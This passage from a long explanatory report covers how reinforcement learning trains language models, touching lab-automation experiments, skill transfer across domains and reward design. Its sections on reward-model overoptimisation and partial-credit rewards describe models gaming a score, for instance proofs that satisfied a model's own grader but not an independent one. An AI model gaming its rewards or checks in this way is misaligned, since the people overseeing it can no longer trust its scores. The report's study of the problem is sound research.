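| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, fuller data and the paper with the previous best result |
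| 5 | 62 | None reported |
| 6 | 128 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against an expert-written rubric |

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but the researchers had changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much GPT-5's tools contributed.

Part of the saving also came from the robot procedure, rather than GPT-5, setting the amounts of lysate and DNA. These two ingredients accounted for over 90% of the previous record's cost, and the procedure fixed both at lower amounts than in the record mixture. The paper's figures imply that the cost per litre of reaction fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, mostly because less lysate and DNA were used. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein with less of both.

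At first, measurement noise was large enough to hide most improvements. Repeated reactions on the same plate varied by more than 40%, so even the average of four had a standard error of about 20%. Better solutions and dispensing reduced the typical variation to 17% and the standard error of that average to 8.5%.

Yields in the small plates also didn't reliably predict results in the final test, which people ran by hand in larger tubes where the reactions get more oxygen. Among the six best mixtures, the one with the lowest plate yield, 0.29 grams per litre, tied for the highest yield in tubes, at 3.04. The one with the highest plate yield, 0.78, came fifth in tubes. Six mixtures with large measurement errors can't establish a general pattern, but they show how a score from a physical experiment can still measure something slightly different from the goal. When the researchers used one mixture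 to make 12 other proteins, they could detect nine, and only six were abundant enough to appear in a standard gel test.

The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, including those in follow-up work. AlphaZero played that many training games of chess in less than half a minute. Smith and colleagues consider this enough data to support RL, but they do not describe training GPT-5 on the results. As with AlphaEvolve, the experiment therefore tests search guided by feedback. It also does not include a comparison with a conventional optimisation program given the same robots and number of reactions.

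People wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the materials, and tested problem solutions by hand. Other projects divide the work in similar ways. VERID, a Google prototype, once seemed to have found a better protein for binding myoglobin, but a control experiment showed that the protein did not recognise the target. The system revised its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still review the sequences and procedures and supervise the robots, according to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026). *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, built around the robot Eve, that proposes and evaluates experiments on yeast while scientists set the research priorities.

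Laboratories of this kind are older than language-model agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites A-Lab, which combined robots, databases and machine learning to make inorganic materials. It argues that a language model adds planning and a flexible interface, but the laboratory still needs reliable instruments and procedures. Reliable interpretation of the data matters too. Outside chemists disputed A-Lab's claims of new materials, partly because they did not trust its automated reading of X-ray data.

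### Ranking hypotheses without an experiment

Laboratory tests are slow, so researchers want to choose carefully what to test. Google's Co-Scientist uses language models to generate and rank hypotheses. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), one agent writes a hypothesis, another reviews it using web searches, and a third compares hypotheses in pairs. The results update each hypothesis's Elo rating, as in chess. When the hypotheses stop improving, another agent combines the best ones into new candidates, which are compared in the same way. A scientist receives the final report.

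Here a model picks the winner of each comparison, whereas in chess the rules determine who wins. If the model picks a well-argued false hypothesis over an awkward true one 70% of the time, the false one will end up rated about 147 points higher, and more comparisons will only measure that gap more precisely.

The Ginkgo experiment offers some evidence on how well such opinions predict results. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues did not design this as a controlled test, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether the scores helped.

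*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that researchers ran in vitro tests (outside a living body) of Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs and drug combinations. The paper warns against mistaking an idea that is ready to test for a discovery. Even after a good result in cells, much more testing is needed to show that a treatment helps patients.

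Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also proposes new uses for existing drugs. *Put the Lab in the Loop* explains that people choose the disease and run the experiments, while Robin analyses the data and revises its hypotheses. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the 2026 papers on both systems call for closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative results. Published research reports successes more often than failures, so a model that learns mainly from it has less information about which ideas don't work.

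### Scores, costs and results

Of the systems below, only AlphaTensor learned from its own tree search as AlphaZero does, and its score was exact and quick to compute. The others used part of the method or a different kind of search.

| Domain and method | Reward or score | Cost of a trial | Fidelity of the score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication: AlphaTensor, RL with tree search | Number of multiplications, or running time | A short computation | Exact for the number of multiplications | 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices modulo 2, down from 49 |
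| Algorithms and mathematics: AlphaEvolve, program search | A function written by the user | Seconds to about 100 hours of computing | Exact for many mathematical problems, if the function captures the goal | Beat the best known result on about 20% of more than 50 problems |
| Chemical synthesis: tree search with supervised networks | Reaching purchasable chemicals by plausible reactions | A short computation | Learned from published reactions | Routes for almost twice as many molecules as a traditional search |
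| Fusion plasma: RL | Accuracy of the plasma's shape and current | A simulation, then time on a real tokamak | Depends on the simulator; real experiments check it | Up to 65% better shape accuracy than earlier RL in simulation |
| Chip layout: AlphaChip, RL | Estimated wire length and crowding | A quick estimate | Approximate | In use at Alphabet; its advantage over other methods is disputed |
| Chemistry questions: ether0, RL with written reasoning | Programs, learned models and recorded experiments | A short computation | From exact to approximate, depending on the task | Beat general models on all open-ended categories |
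| Protein binders: Claude with design tools | Predicted fit, followed by a laboratory test | Computing, then making and testing a protein | 27% of the selected designs bound | Binders for 14 of 15 targets |
| Protein production: GPT-5 with a robot laboratory | Measured yield and cost | Materials and usually 20 hours of incubation | Noisy, and small plates differ from tubes | 40% lower cost per gram |
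| Biomedical hypotheses: Co-Scientist, model tournament | Another model's preference | Calls to a language model | Unknown until someone runs an experiment | Leukaemia drug candidates for laboratory tests |

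## Whether training in one domain improves others

The developers of ether0 had to prepare problems and scores for 375 tasks to improve one model at chemistry. Developers could skip some of that work if skills transferred between domains, for example if RL on mathematics also made a model better at chemistry.

Researchers test for skill transfer in two ways. Some compare already released models with their base models, both in the domains the RL covered and in others. These studies can include many models, but the models differ in their data, algorithms and length of training, so it is hard to say what caused a gain or a loss. Other researchers train one model on a single domain, keep everything else the same, and test it on several domains. This isolates the effect of the training domain, but training is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models.

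### Released models and single-domain runs

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their base models. It used 16 benchmarks, grouped into mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and fact-checking). On average, the trained models scored 2.9 percentage points higher than their base models in the domains they had trained on and 3.2 points lower in other domains.

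These averages depend heavily on a few models. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training domains, while the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they had trained on. Outside programming, the 7-billion-parameter version of a programming model called Absolute Zero Reasoner fell by 23 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version rose by 24.

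Training on mathematics or programming improved performance in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, while models trained only on programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. But models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share structured reasoning with fixed logical steps, whereas a legal or medical question may require judgement about incomplete information.

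In the controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B three separate times, on 40,000 problems from mathematics, programming or knowledge tasks. Training on mathematics raised the model's mathematics score by 3.1 points but lowered its average in the other two domains by 1.8 points. The loss came from knowledge tasks, since its programming score rose. Training on programming also lowered the score on knowledge tasks. Training on knowledge tasks improved mathematics but made the model worse at knowledge tasks, which Hu and colleagues attribute to how much those tasks vary. The training problems may also have had little in common with the benchmarks.

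This starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have picked up whatever general habits RL would have taught it. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on mathematics instead raised its scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. The second gain is small but statistically significant. The researchers' conclusion that RL on one domain doesn't reliably help in others is sound, but this run shows that it sometimes does.

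### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. To test whether the training method mattered, the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using either RL or supervised training on worked solutions. The gains from RL carried over more widely than those from supervised training.

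*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that a model became worse at some other skills after supervised training on mathematics. A model trained by RL kept a more even set of skills, though it gained little outside mathematics.

A likely reason RL does less damage to other domains than supervised training is that supervised training pushes a model towards text someone else wrote, including its style and length. RL reinforces answers the model wrote itself, so it is less likely to change behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. This doesn't explain why RL would improve a second domain.

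In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of the difference. They took true theorems, removed one condition from each, and kept 4,707 of the resulting false statements. To illustrate, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false, and 2 is a counterexample. For each statement, a short program checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and contradicts the conclusion.

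Qwen3-4B was first trained to imitate correct counterexamples. When then given 347 true theorems in the same style of prompt as in training, it recognised none as true. It had trained only on false statements and had learned to offer a counterexample to everything. RL raised the share it recognised to 66%, compared with 27% for the original model, although the RL problems didn't include any true theorems either.

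The reward made a large difference. The 66% came from a reward that depended only on whether the counterexample worked. The model recognised only 33% of the true theorems when it also got partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. With partial credit, it usually earned something for a wrong counterexample and lost points for answering that there was none, so training encouraged it to always offer one. The two rewards led to about the same success at finding counterexamples, so testing only in the training domain would not have revealed the difference.

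RL on counterexamples also improved performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The original model scored 83%, and it scored 82% after imitation and 88% after RL, averaged over four training runs. This is good evidence of transfer from RL itself, but the gain is only five points and both tasks are mathematical.

### Mathematics improves easily, and logic puzzles do not

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their collection, Guru, contains 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not learned from any reasoning model, on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested it on all six.

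The model's mathematics score rose whichever domain it trained on. It rose by 17.0 points after training on mathematics, 16.5 after science, 13.4 after simulation and 5.8 after logic, the smallest gain. Scores in logic, tables and simulation rose much more after training on the same domain than after training on any other. Logic rose by 25.4 points after training on logic and by at most 4.4 after training on another domain. The corresponding figures were 23.2 and 8.7 for tables, and 8.0 and 2.5 for simulation. On one type of logic puzzle, the model solved 4.1% before this training, 42.2% after training on logic and at most 4.7% after training on any other domain.

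Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base model had read a lot of mathematics, code and science before RL, so almost any practice at reasoning brings out what it already knows. It had seen far fewer logic grids, so it had to learn to solve them. They repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and found much the same pattern.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Science training raised the science score by only 3.7 points, less than any other kind of training did. But that score comes from one benchmark with about 200 questions, so it has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between 25 and 4 points in logic is far too large to be noise.

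Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found the same contrast in a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 25.7 points after training on mathematics, 24.2 after logic, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after a mixture of puzzles. The logic problems involved knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model's score on these rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but by only 4 to 13 points after training on the other domains. Its score on the puzzles rose by 27 points after training on puzzles and by 2 to 4 points after training on the other domains.

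The benefit also depends on what the model has already learned. Training the base model on mathematics raised its science score by 9 points. But when Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science first and then on mathematics, its science score fell by 12.9 points. A model trained on mathematics first and then on science scored 2.5 points higher in science than one trained on science alone.

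The choice of problems within a domain also affects how well training carries over to others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one model on their full range of mathematics problems and another mainly on the hard ones. The second model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures whether the weight updates from one domain point in the same direction as those from the others, and uses the result to decide what to train on next.

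### The case where mathematics is the hardest to improve

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) got a different result for mathematics. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, but training on another domain improved mathematics results by at most 4.1 points, and training on SQL lowered them by 4.0 points.

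These figures are not ordinary test gains. A generalisation bound is a level that a model's true average accuracy on a type of problem will exceed with a stated probability. To calculate it for a new domain, the researchers test the model on m problems with n answers to each and subtract

(1 + 1/√n) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

from the measured accuracy, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report how far the bound lies above or below the base model's measured score, so the measured changes are about 2.4 points better than the reported ones. The best gain in mathematics then becomes about 6.5 points, still far below the 18 to 24 that Yang, Wang and colleagues found.

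The two studies used different problems. One used MATH-500, an old benchmark on which some Qwen models improve even when trained with random rewards. Zhu and colleagues drew their test from 456,000 problems that run up to olympiad level, where bringing out knowledge the model already has may not be enough. They also tested copies of the base model trained to imitate the RL-trained models, rather than the RL-trained models themselves. Training changed fewer than 4,000 numbers in each copy, and the copies did not learn everything RL had taught the originals.

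Answer format may matter even more. A grading program checks for the answer in a certain place, so a base model that puts a correct answer elsewhere gets no credit. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, Yang, Wang and colleagues' model scored about 10% before training on mathematics and 19.6% after. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the 9-point gain could come entirely from the model giving more answers that the grader could read.

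The other studies contain similar signs:

- Zouak and colleagues' model scored 13% on MATH-500 before training and 65% after RL. Imitating counterexamples had already brought it to 55%, and the researchers put part of the jump down to format.
- In the comparison of released models, a finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark where every answer is yes, no or maybe. Both scores are far below guessing, so they say little about medical reasoning.
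- The largest transfer that Zhu and colleagues found, 25.9 points, was from mathematics to general knowledge. In both domains the model had to put its final answer in a box, a convention that programming and SQL did not use.

Learning the answer format doesn't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the model already gave readable answers. It also doesn't affect comparisons between models that have all learned the format, such as the finding that only logic training helps much with logic. But a gain over an untrained base model probably overstates how much reasoning has transferred, because some of the gain comes from learning the format. A fairer baseline would be a model trained only to present its answers correctly.

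### From games to written reasoning

Self-play in games led to AlphaZero, but the skills learned in one game did not carry over to others. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord recalls that training DeepMind's Atari system on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another, though DeepMind had hoped the skills would transfer. For those networks, the games had only pixels and a controller in common. A language model, by contrast, can describe its reasoning in words, and the same words may be useful in a card game and an algebra problem.

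*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models by self-play on several two-player zero-sum games, without any mathematics problems, then tests them on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. Scores improved by up to 10.5%. Models trained to imitate expert play did worse than the self-play models on all eight, which suggests that models learn more from winning and losing than from copying good moves.

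The researchers also counted how often three habits appeared in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. The models calculated expected values (averages of possible outcomes, weighted by probability) in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This difference is plausible because most mathematics problems don't involve chance. The counts can't show that the habits caused any of the correct answers.

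It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on games. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on logic problems and puzzles, without an opponent or self-play, raised MATH-500 scores by 18 to 24 points. If the base models in *SPIRAL* respond to training as readily, another non-mathematical task might have worked as well as games. *SPIRAL* provides evidence that playing games can improve written reasoning, but only weak evidence that self-play is an especially good way to improve it.

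The table brings these results together. Changes are in percentage points except for *SPIRAL*.

| Study | Starting model | RL training | Change in the training domain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, released models | 18 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Various | +2.9 on average | −3.2 on average |
| Hu and colleagues, controlled run | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 |
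| Hu and colleagues, controlled run | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | +6.5 | +1.4 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | – | Wider benefits than from supervised training |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Each of six domains | +3.7 to +25.4 | Mathematics +5.8 to +16.5; logic +1.0 to +4.4 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Each of four domains | +25.7 to +76.6 | Mathematics +18.2 to +24.2; logic +3.6 to +12.8; puzzles +2.3 to +3.8 |
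| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Each of four domains | At least +9 to +51 | Bounds from −4.0 to +25.9 |
| Zouak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Counterexamples, after imitation | +16 to +19 | GSM8K +5 |
| *SPIRAL* | Several | Games | – | Up to 10.5% higher on reasoning benchmarks |

### What small models can show about large ones

A controlled training run on a small model can show that transfer happens, or that it doesn't happen automatically. It can also reveal problems with the measurements, because researchers can inspect the training data and repeat the run. But researchers can't use it to estimate how much transfer to expect in a frontier model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

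Model size alone made little difference within the range these studies cover. Hu and colleagues found that larger models did not transfer better, and Guru's results were similar at 7 and 32 billion parameters. But leading models are probably many times larger. Their RL runs also last longer and include tasks with many steps, while most of the studies here used a few thousand to 40,000 problems with one answer each. Nearly all the controlled runs used Qwen models, which are unusually easy to improve in mathematics.

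The leading companies also train on many domains at once, so fewer tasks count as unfamiliar. Cheng, Hao and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, training on all six of their domains together and testing on two benchmarks outside them. Their 7-billion-parameter model did not beat the three comparable models, which were trained on mathematics or science, on either benchmark. Their 32-billion-parameter model beat both models it was compared with on both benchmarks, by 0.2 points on one and 5.5 on the other. Broad training may help larger models more, but two benchmarks are too few to tell. In the River experiments, training also transferred to new kinds of terminal task, though those closely resembled the training tasks.

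### Ord and Anthropic on the largest models

Ord doubts that RL will make models better across the board. His argument starts from how much a model can learn from each token. When a model learns to predict text, every token provides information, which Ord puts at about 3 bits for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result carries

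−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.14 when p is 0.02. At best, then, RL provides 0.0001 bits per token, about one thirty-thousandth as much as text prediction. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about one in three million.

Ord suspects that RL can make a model extremely good at the tasks it trains on but adds little breadth. Training on text taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so a better score in one area usually meant improvement in others too. He notes that RL's great successes are in mathematics and software, the subjects companies chose for the extra training. He expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as RL grows. He offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that some bits of information are worth more than others, and that partial credit could provide more bits.

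The small-model studies support Ord's conclusion better than his reasoning. Models mostly needed separate training to improve at logic, tables and SQL, and they often got worse at knowledge tasks. Hu and colleagues also found that the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened during training, as Ord predicts, and then levelled off. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that gains on open-ended tasks levelled off when a verifier supplied the reward.

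But a change that contains little information can still help in many domains. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the whole change to the mathematics model fits into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, and it improved results in all three other domains. Some of the improvement may have been in answer format. Reinforcing a habit such as checking each step could also take very little information and help with many kinds of problem.

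Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) interprets the trends differently, though it does not respond to Ord. It judges a stall in progress unlikely because every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including less precise ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended work in Claude Code reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

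Anthropic also tested models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared that step with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview, released later, won 64%. Anthropic notes that it chose moments when the human's decision could have been better, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than its researchers. Claude also decided which Claude Code sessions counted as successes.

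These trends are good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving at more than narrow exercises. They are much weaker evidence of skill transfer, because the company does not say which tasks it used in RL or compare a model's performance on one kind of task before and after training on another. Performance on the open-ended tasks could have improved because Anthropic trained on similar ones, or because the newer models were built on better base models. These tasks also all involve software or AI research, which are close to the domains where RL already works well. Ord's prediction concerns subjects that companies have not chosen to train on, so both he and Anthropic could be right.

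## Tasks that are hard to check or to repeat

No program can score a legal argument, a piece of medical advice or a business plan, so developers need another source of reward to use RL on such tasks. Other tasks are easy to score but hard to repeat. Profit is a simple score for a company, but nobody can start the same company a thousand times to find out which decisions mattered.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

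Exam questions in most subjects come with a reference answer, but a simple rule often can't tell whether a response agrees with it. If the reference is "vitamin C" and the response is "ascorbic acid", a rule that looks for matching words marks a right answer wrong. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), Su, Yu and colleagues use a language model as the verifier instead. An earlier version of the paper, *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025), describes the procedure. The verifier reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The reward is either that output or, in the "soft" variant, the probability the verifier assigns to a match.

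Su and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, as the judge in an RL run on 40,000 questions. The questions came from school mathematics and from college exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to imitate the judge's 160,000 verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards from this verifier beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%.

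That comparison exaggerates the verifier's contribution, because the small model had trained on questions like those in the test. In the 2025 version, a model trained with a simple matching rule also beat the 72-billion-parameter model, by 57.2% to 47.4% in mathematics and 24.2% to 22.6% across the other subjects. Better evidence for the learned verifier is that rule-based training could get worse as Su and colleagues added more free-form questions. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also marked the tests, so if the verifier had copied its mistakes, the same kinds of wrong answer could count as correct in both training and testing. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with Qwen's, so this is less of a worry.

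Developers can also rewrite questions so that a rule can check the answers. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) put questions from science, law, the humanities and other fields into multiple-choice or short-answer form and mixed them with mathematics problems for RL. The best mixture had two parts general reasoning to one part mathematics. Compared with the base model, accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points on MATH-500, 12.8 on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) and 11.3 on GPQA-Diamond. Some of this gain probably comes from learning the answer format, as in other comparisons with untrained base models. Multiple choice also lets a model earn the reward by guessing.

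### The probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a judge. The model writes its reasoning z for a question x, and the program then calculates how likely the model would be to continue with the reference answer y*:

reward = π(y* | x, z)

If the model is 60% likely to write the reference answer, "vitamin C", after one line of reasoning and 10% likely after another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. Each reward equals the average the model would get if it wrote many answers after that line of reasoning and a program checked them for an exact match, but calculating it directly is less noisy. Training also makes the reference answer itself more likely, in proportion to the reward. On general-knowledge, science and mathematics benchmarks, the method matched or beat RL with a model as verifier.

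The method suits short answers, because the probability of producing the exact reference wording falls quickly with length. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.11, and a hundred-token answer about 2 in 10 billion. Here too, "ascorbic acid" gets no credit if the reference answer is "vitamin C", since only the reference wording counts.

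### Lists of criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, score a response against a list of criteria written for that particular question. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A rubric might give 5 points for warning about the kidneys, 3 for suggesting they ask a pharmacist and 2 for plain language. A response that gives the warning in plain language but doesn't mention a pharmacist gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

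The researchers used language models to write the rubrics, with reference answers as a guide, and trained on medical and scientific questions. Their best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with using a judge that scored responses without a rubric. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the larger gain comes from a test that closely resembles the reward, and that reward covers only the criteria included in the rubric.

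### Rewards learned from preferences

For open-ended conversation, developers usually collect comparisons. People, or other models, read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a score r, such that the chance of preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A lead of one point means A wins 73% of the time. RL then maximises the average score, usually minus a penalty β · KL for moving away from the original model. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), needs no reference answers.

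Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises such a score too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the original model. When they picked the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

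d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL distance of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The smaller model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score can't see the decline. RL followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, could withstand more optimisation. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. The same problem occurred outside a simulation with MiniMax's M2, whose proofs scored increasingly well with its own grader but not with an independent one.

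### The prompts or the reward

A model trained by RLHF usually practises on conversation, and one trained with a verifier usually practises on mathematics, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the training prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* separates the two effects by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, with the same RL algorithm throughout. The prompts were competition mathematics, exam-style questions from many fields, or chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier with access to the reference answer or a reward model without it.

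| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
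| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training prompts and the choice between a verifier and a reward model barely affect scores in mathematics and code, but both affect chat scores. Training on chat requests, which had no reference answers, improved MATH-500 scores about as much as training on mathematics. Replacing the verifier with the reward model made little difference to chat scores when the training prompts were mathematics problems, where there is little to judge beyond the answer. It raised chat scores when the prompts were questions from many fields, and training on chat prompts raised them most. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

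The mathematics runs with a verifier did improve conversation, though. On Arena-Hard they achieved 71% of the gain from the chat runs with a reward model, and on AlpacaEval 2 they achieved 45%.

The mathematics result fits the view that almost any RL brings out abilities that Qwen models already have. In an error analysis, most of the MATH-500 gains came from better reasoning, and format errors changed little. But on the harder AIME problems, training on mathematics with a verifier still scored higher, at 14.3% to 11.7%. *Where and What to Reward?* suggests that a good reward model may detect some correct reasoning, which would explain why it can replace the verifier on easier problems.

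Language models also judged the chat benchmarks, so the scores may reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the runs similarly but scored them much lower. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave chat training 21.9 and mathematics training with a verifier 8.9. Each run also lasted only 60 updates. Chat scores were still rising as the number of prompts and updates grew, so the experiment did not reach the point where Gao and colleagues' curve turns down.

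### Attempts that cannot start again

Even a perfectly reliable check is of limited use if the model can make only a few attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel from the same starting point. His main example was computer use, where progress had been slower than in programming even though checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code base, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept repeating the same purchase.

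Computer use is an imperfect test of this argument, because Patel mentions two other causes of models' difficulty with it: they see less good visual data before RL, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He also expects repetition to become easier. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour now but will take much less once models can write accurate copies themselves. If computer use then improves quickly, that would support his argument, because only the ease of repetition would have changed. AI companies already consider repeatable practice worth paying for. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

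A model may also be able to use a real service successfully after practising elsewhere. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. One simple app is weak evidence, but the agent did not need thousands of attempts at the real App Store.

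The argument is stronger for long projects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. If each attempt were a six-month business venture and a company could run 1,000 at a time, 5.3 million attempts would take about 2,650 years. The attempts also would not be comparable, because the market would change in the meantime and the ventures would affect one another. Patel gives court cases and election campaigns as further examples. Nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered.

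In Patel's account, AI companies are betting that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will teach models to plan, recover from errors and learn within a session, and that these skills will carry over to projects that can't be repeated. Patel calls this transfer an open question, and his evidence against it is slight. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and infers that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones. But Amodei was talking about the length of the text a model reads, not the length of a project.

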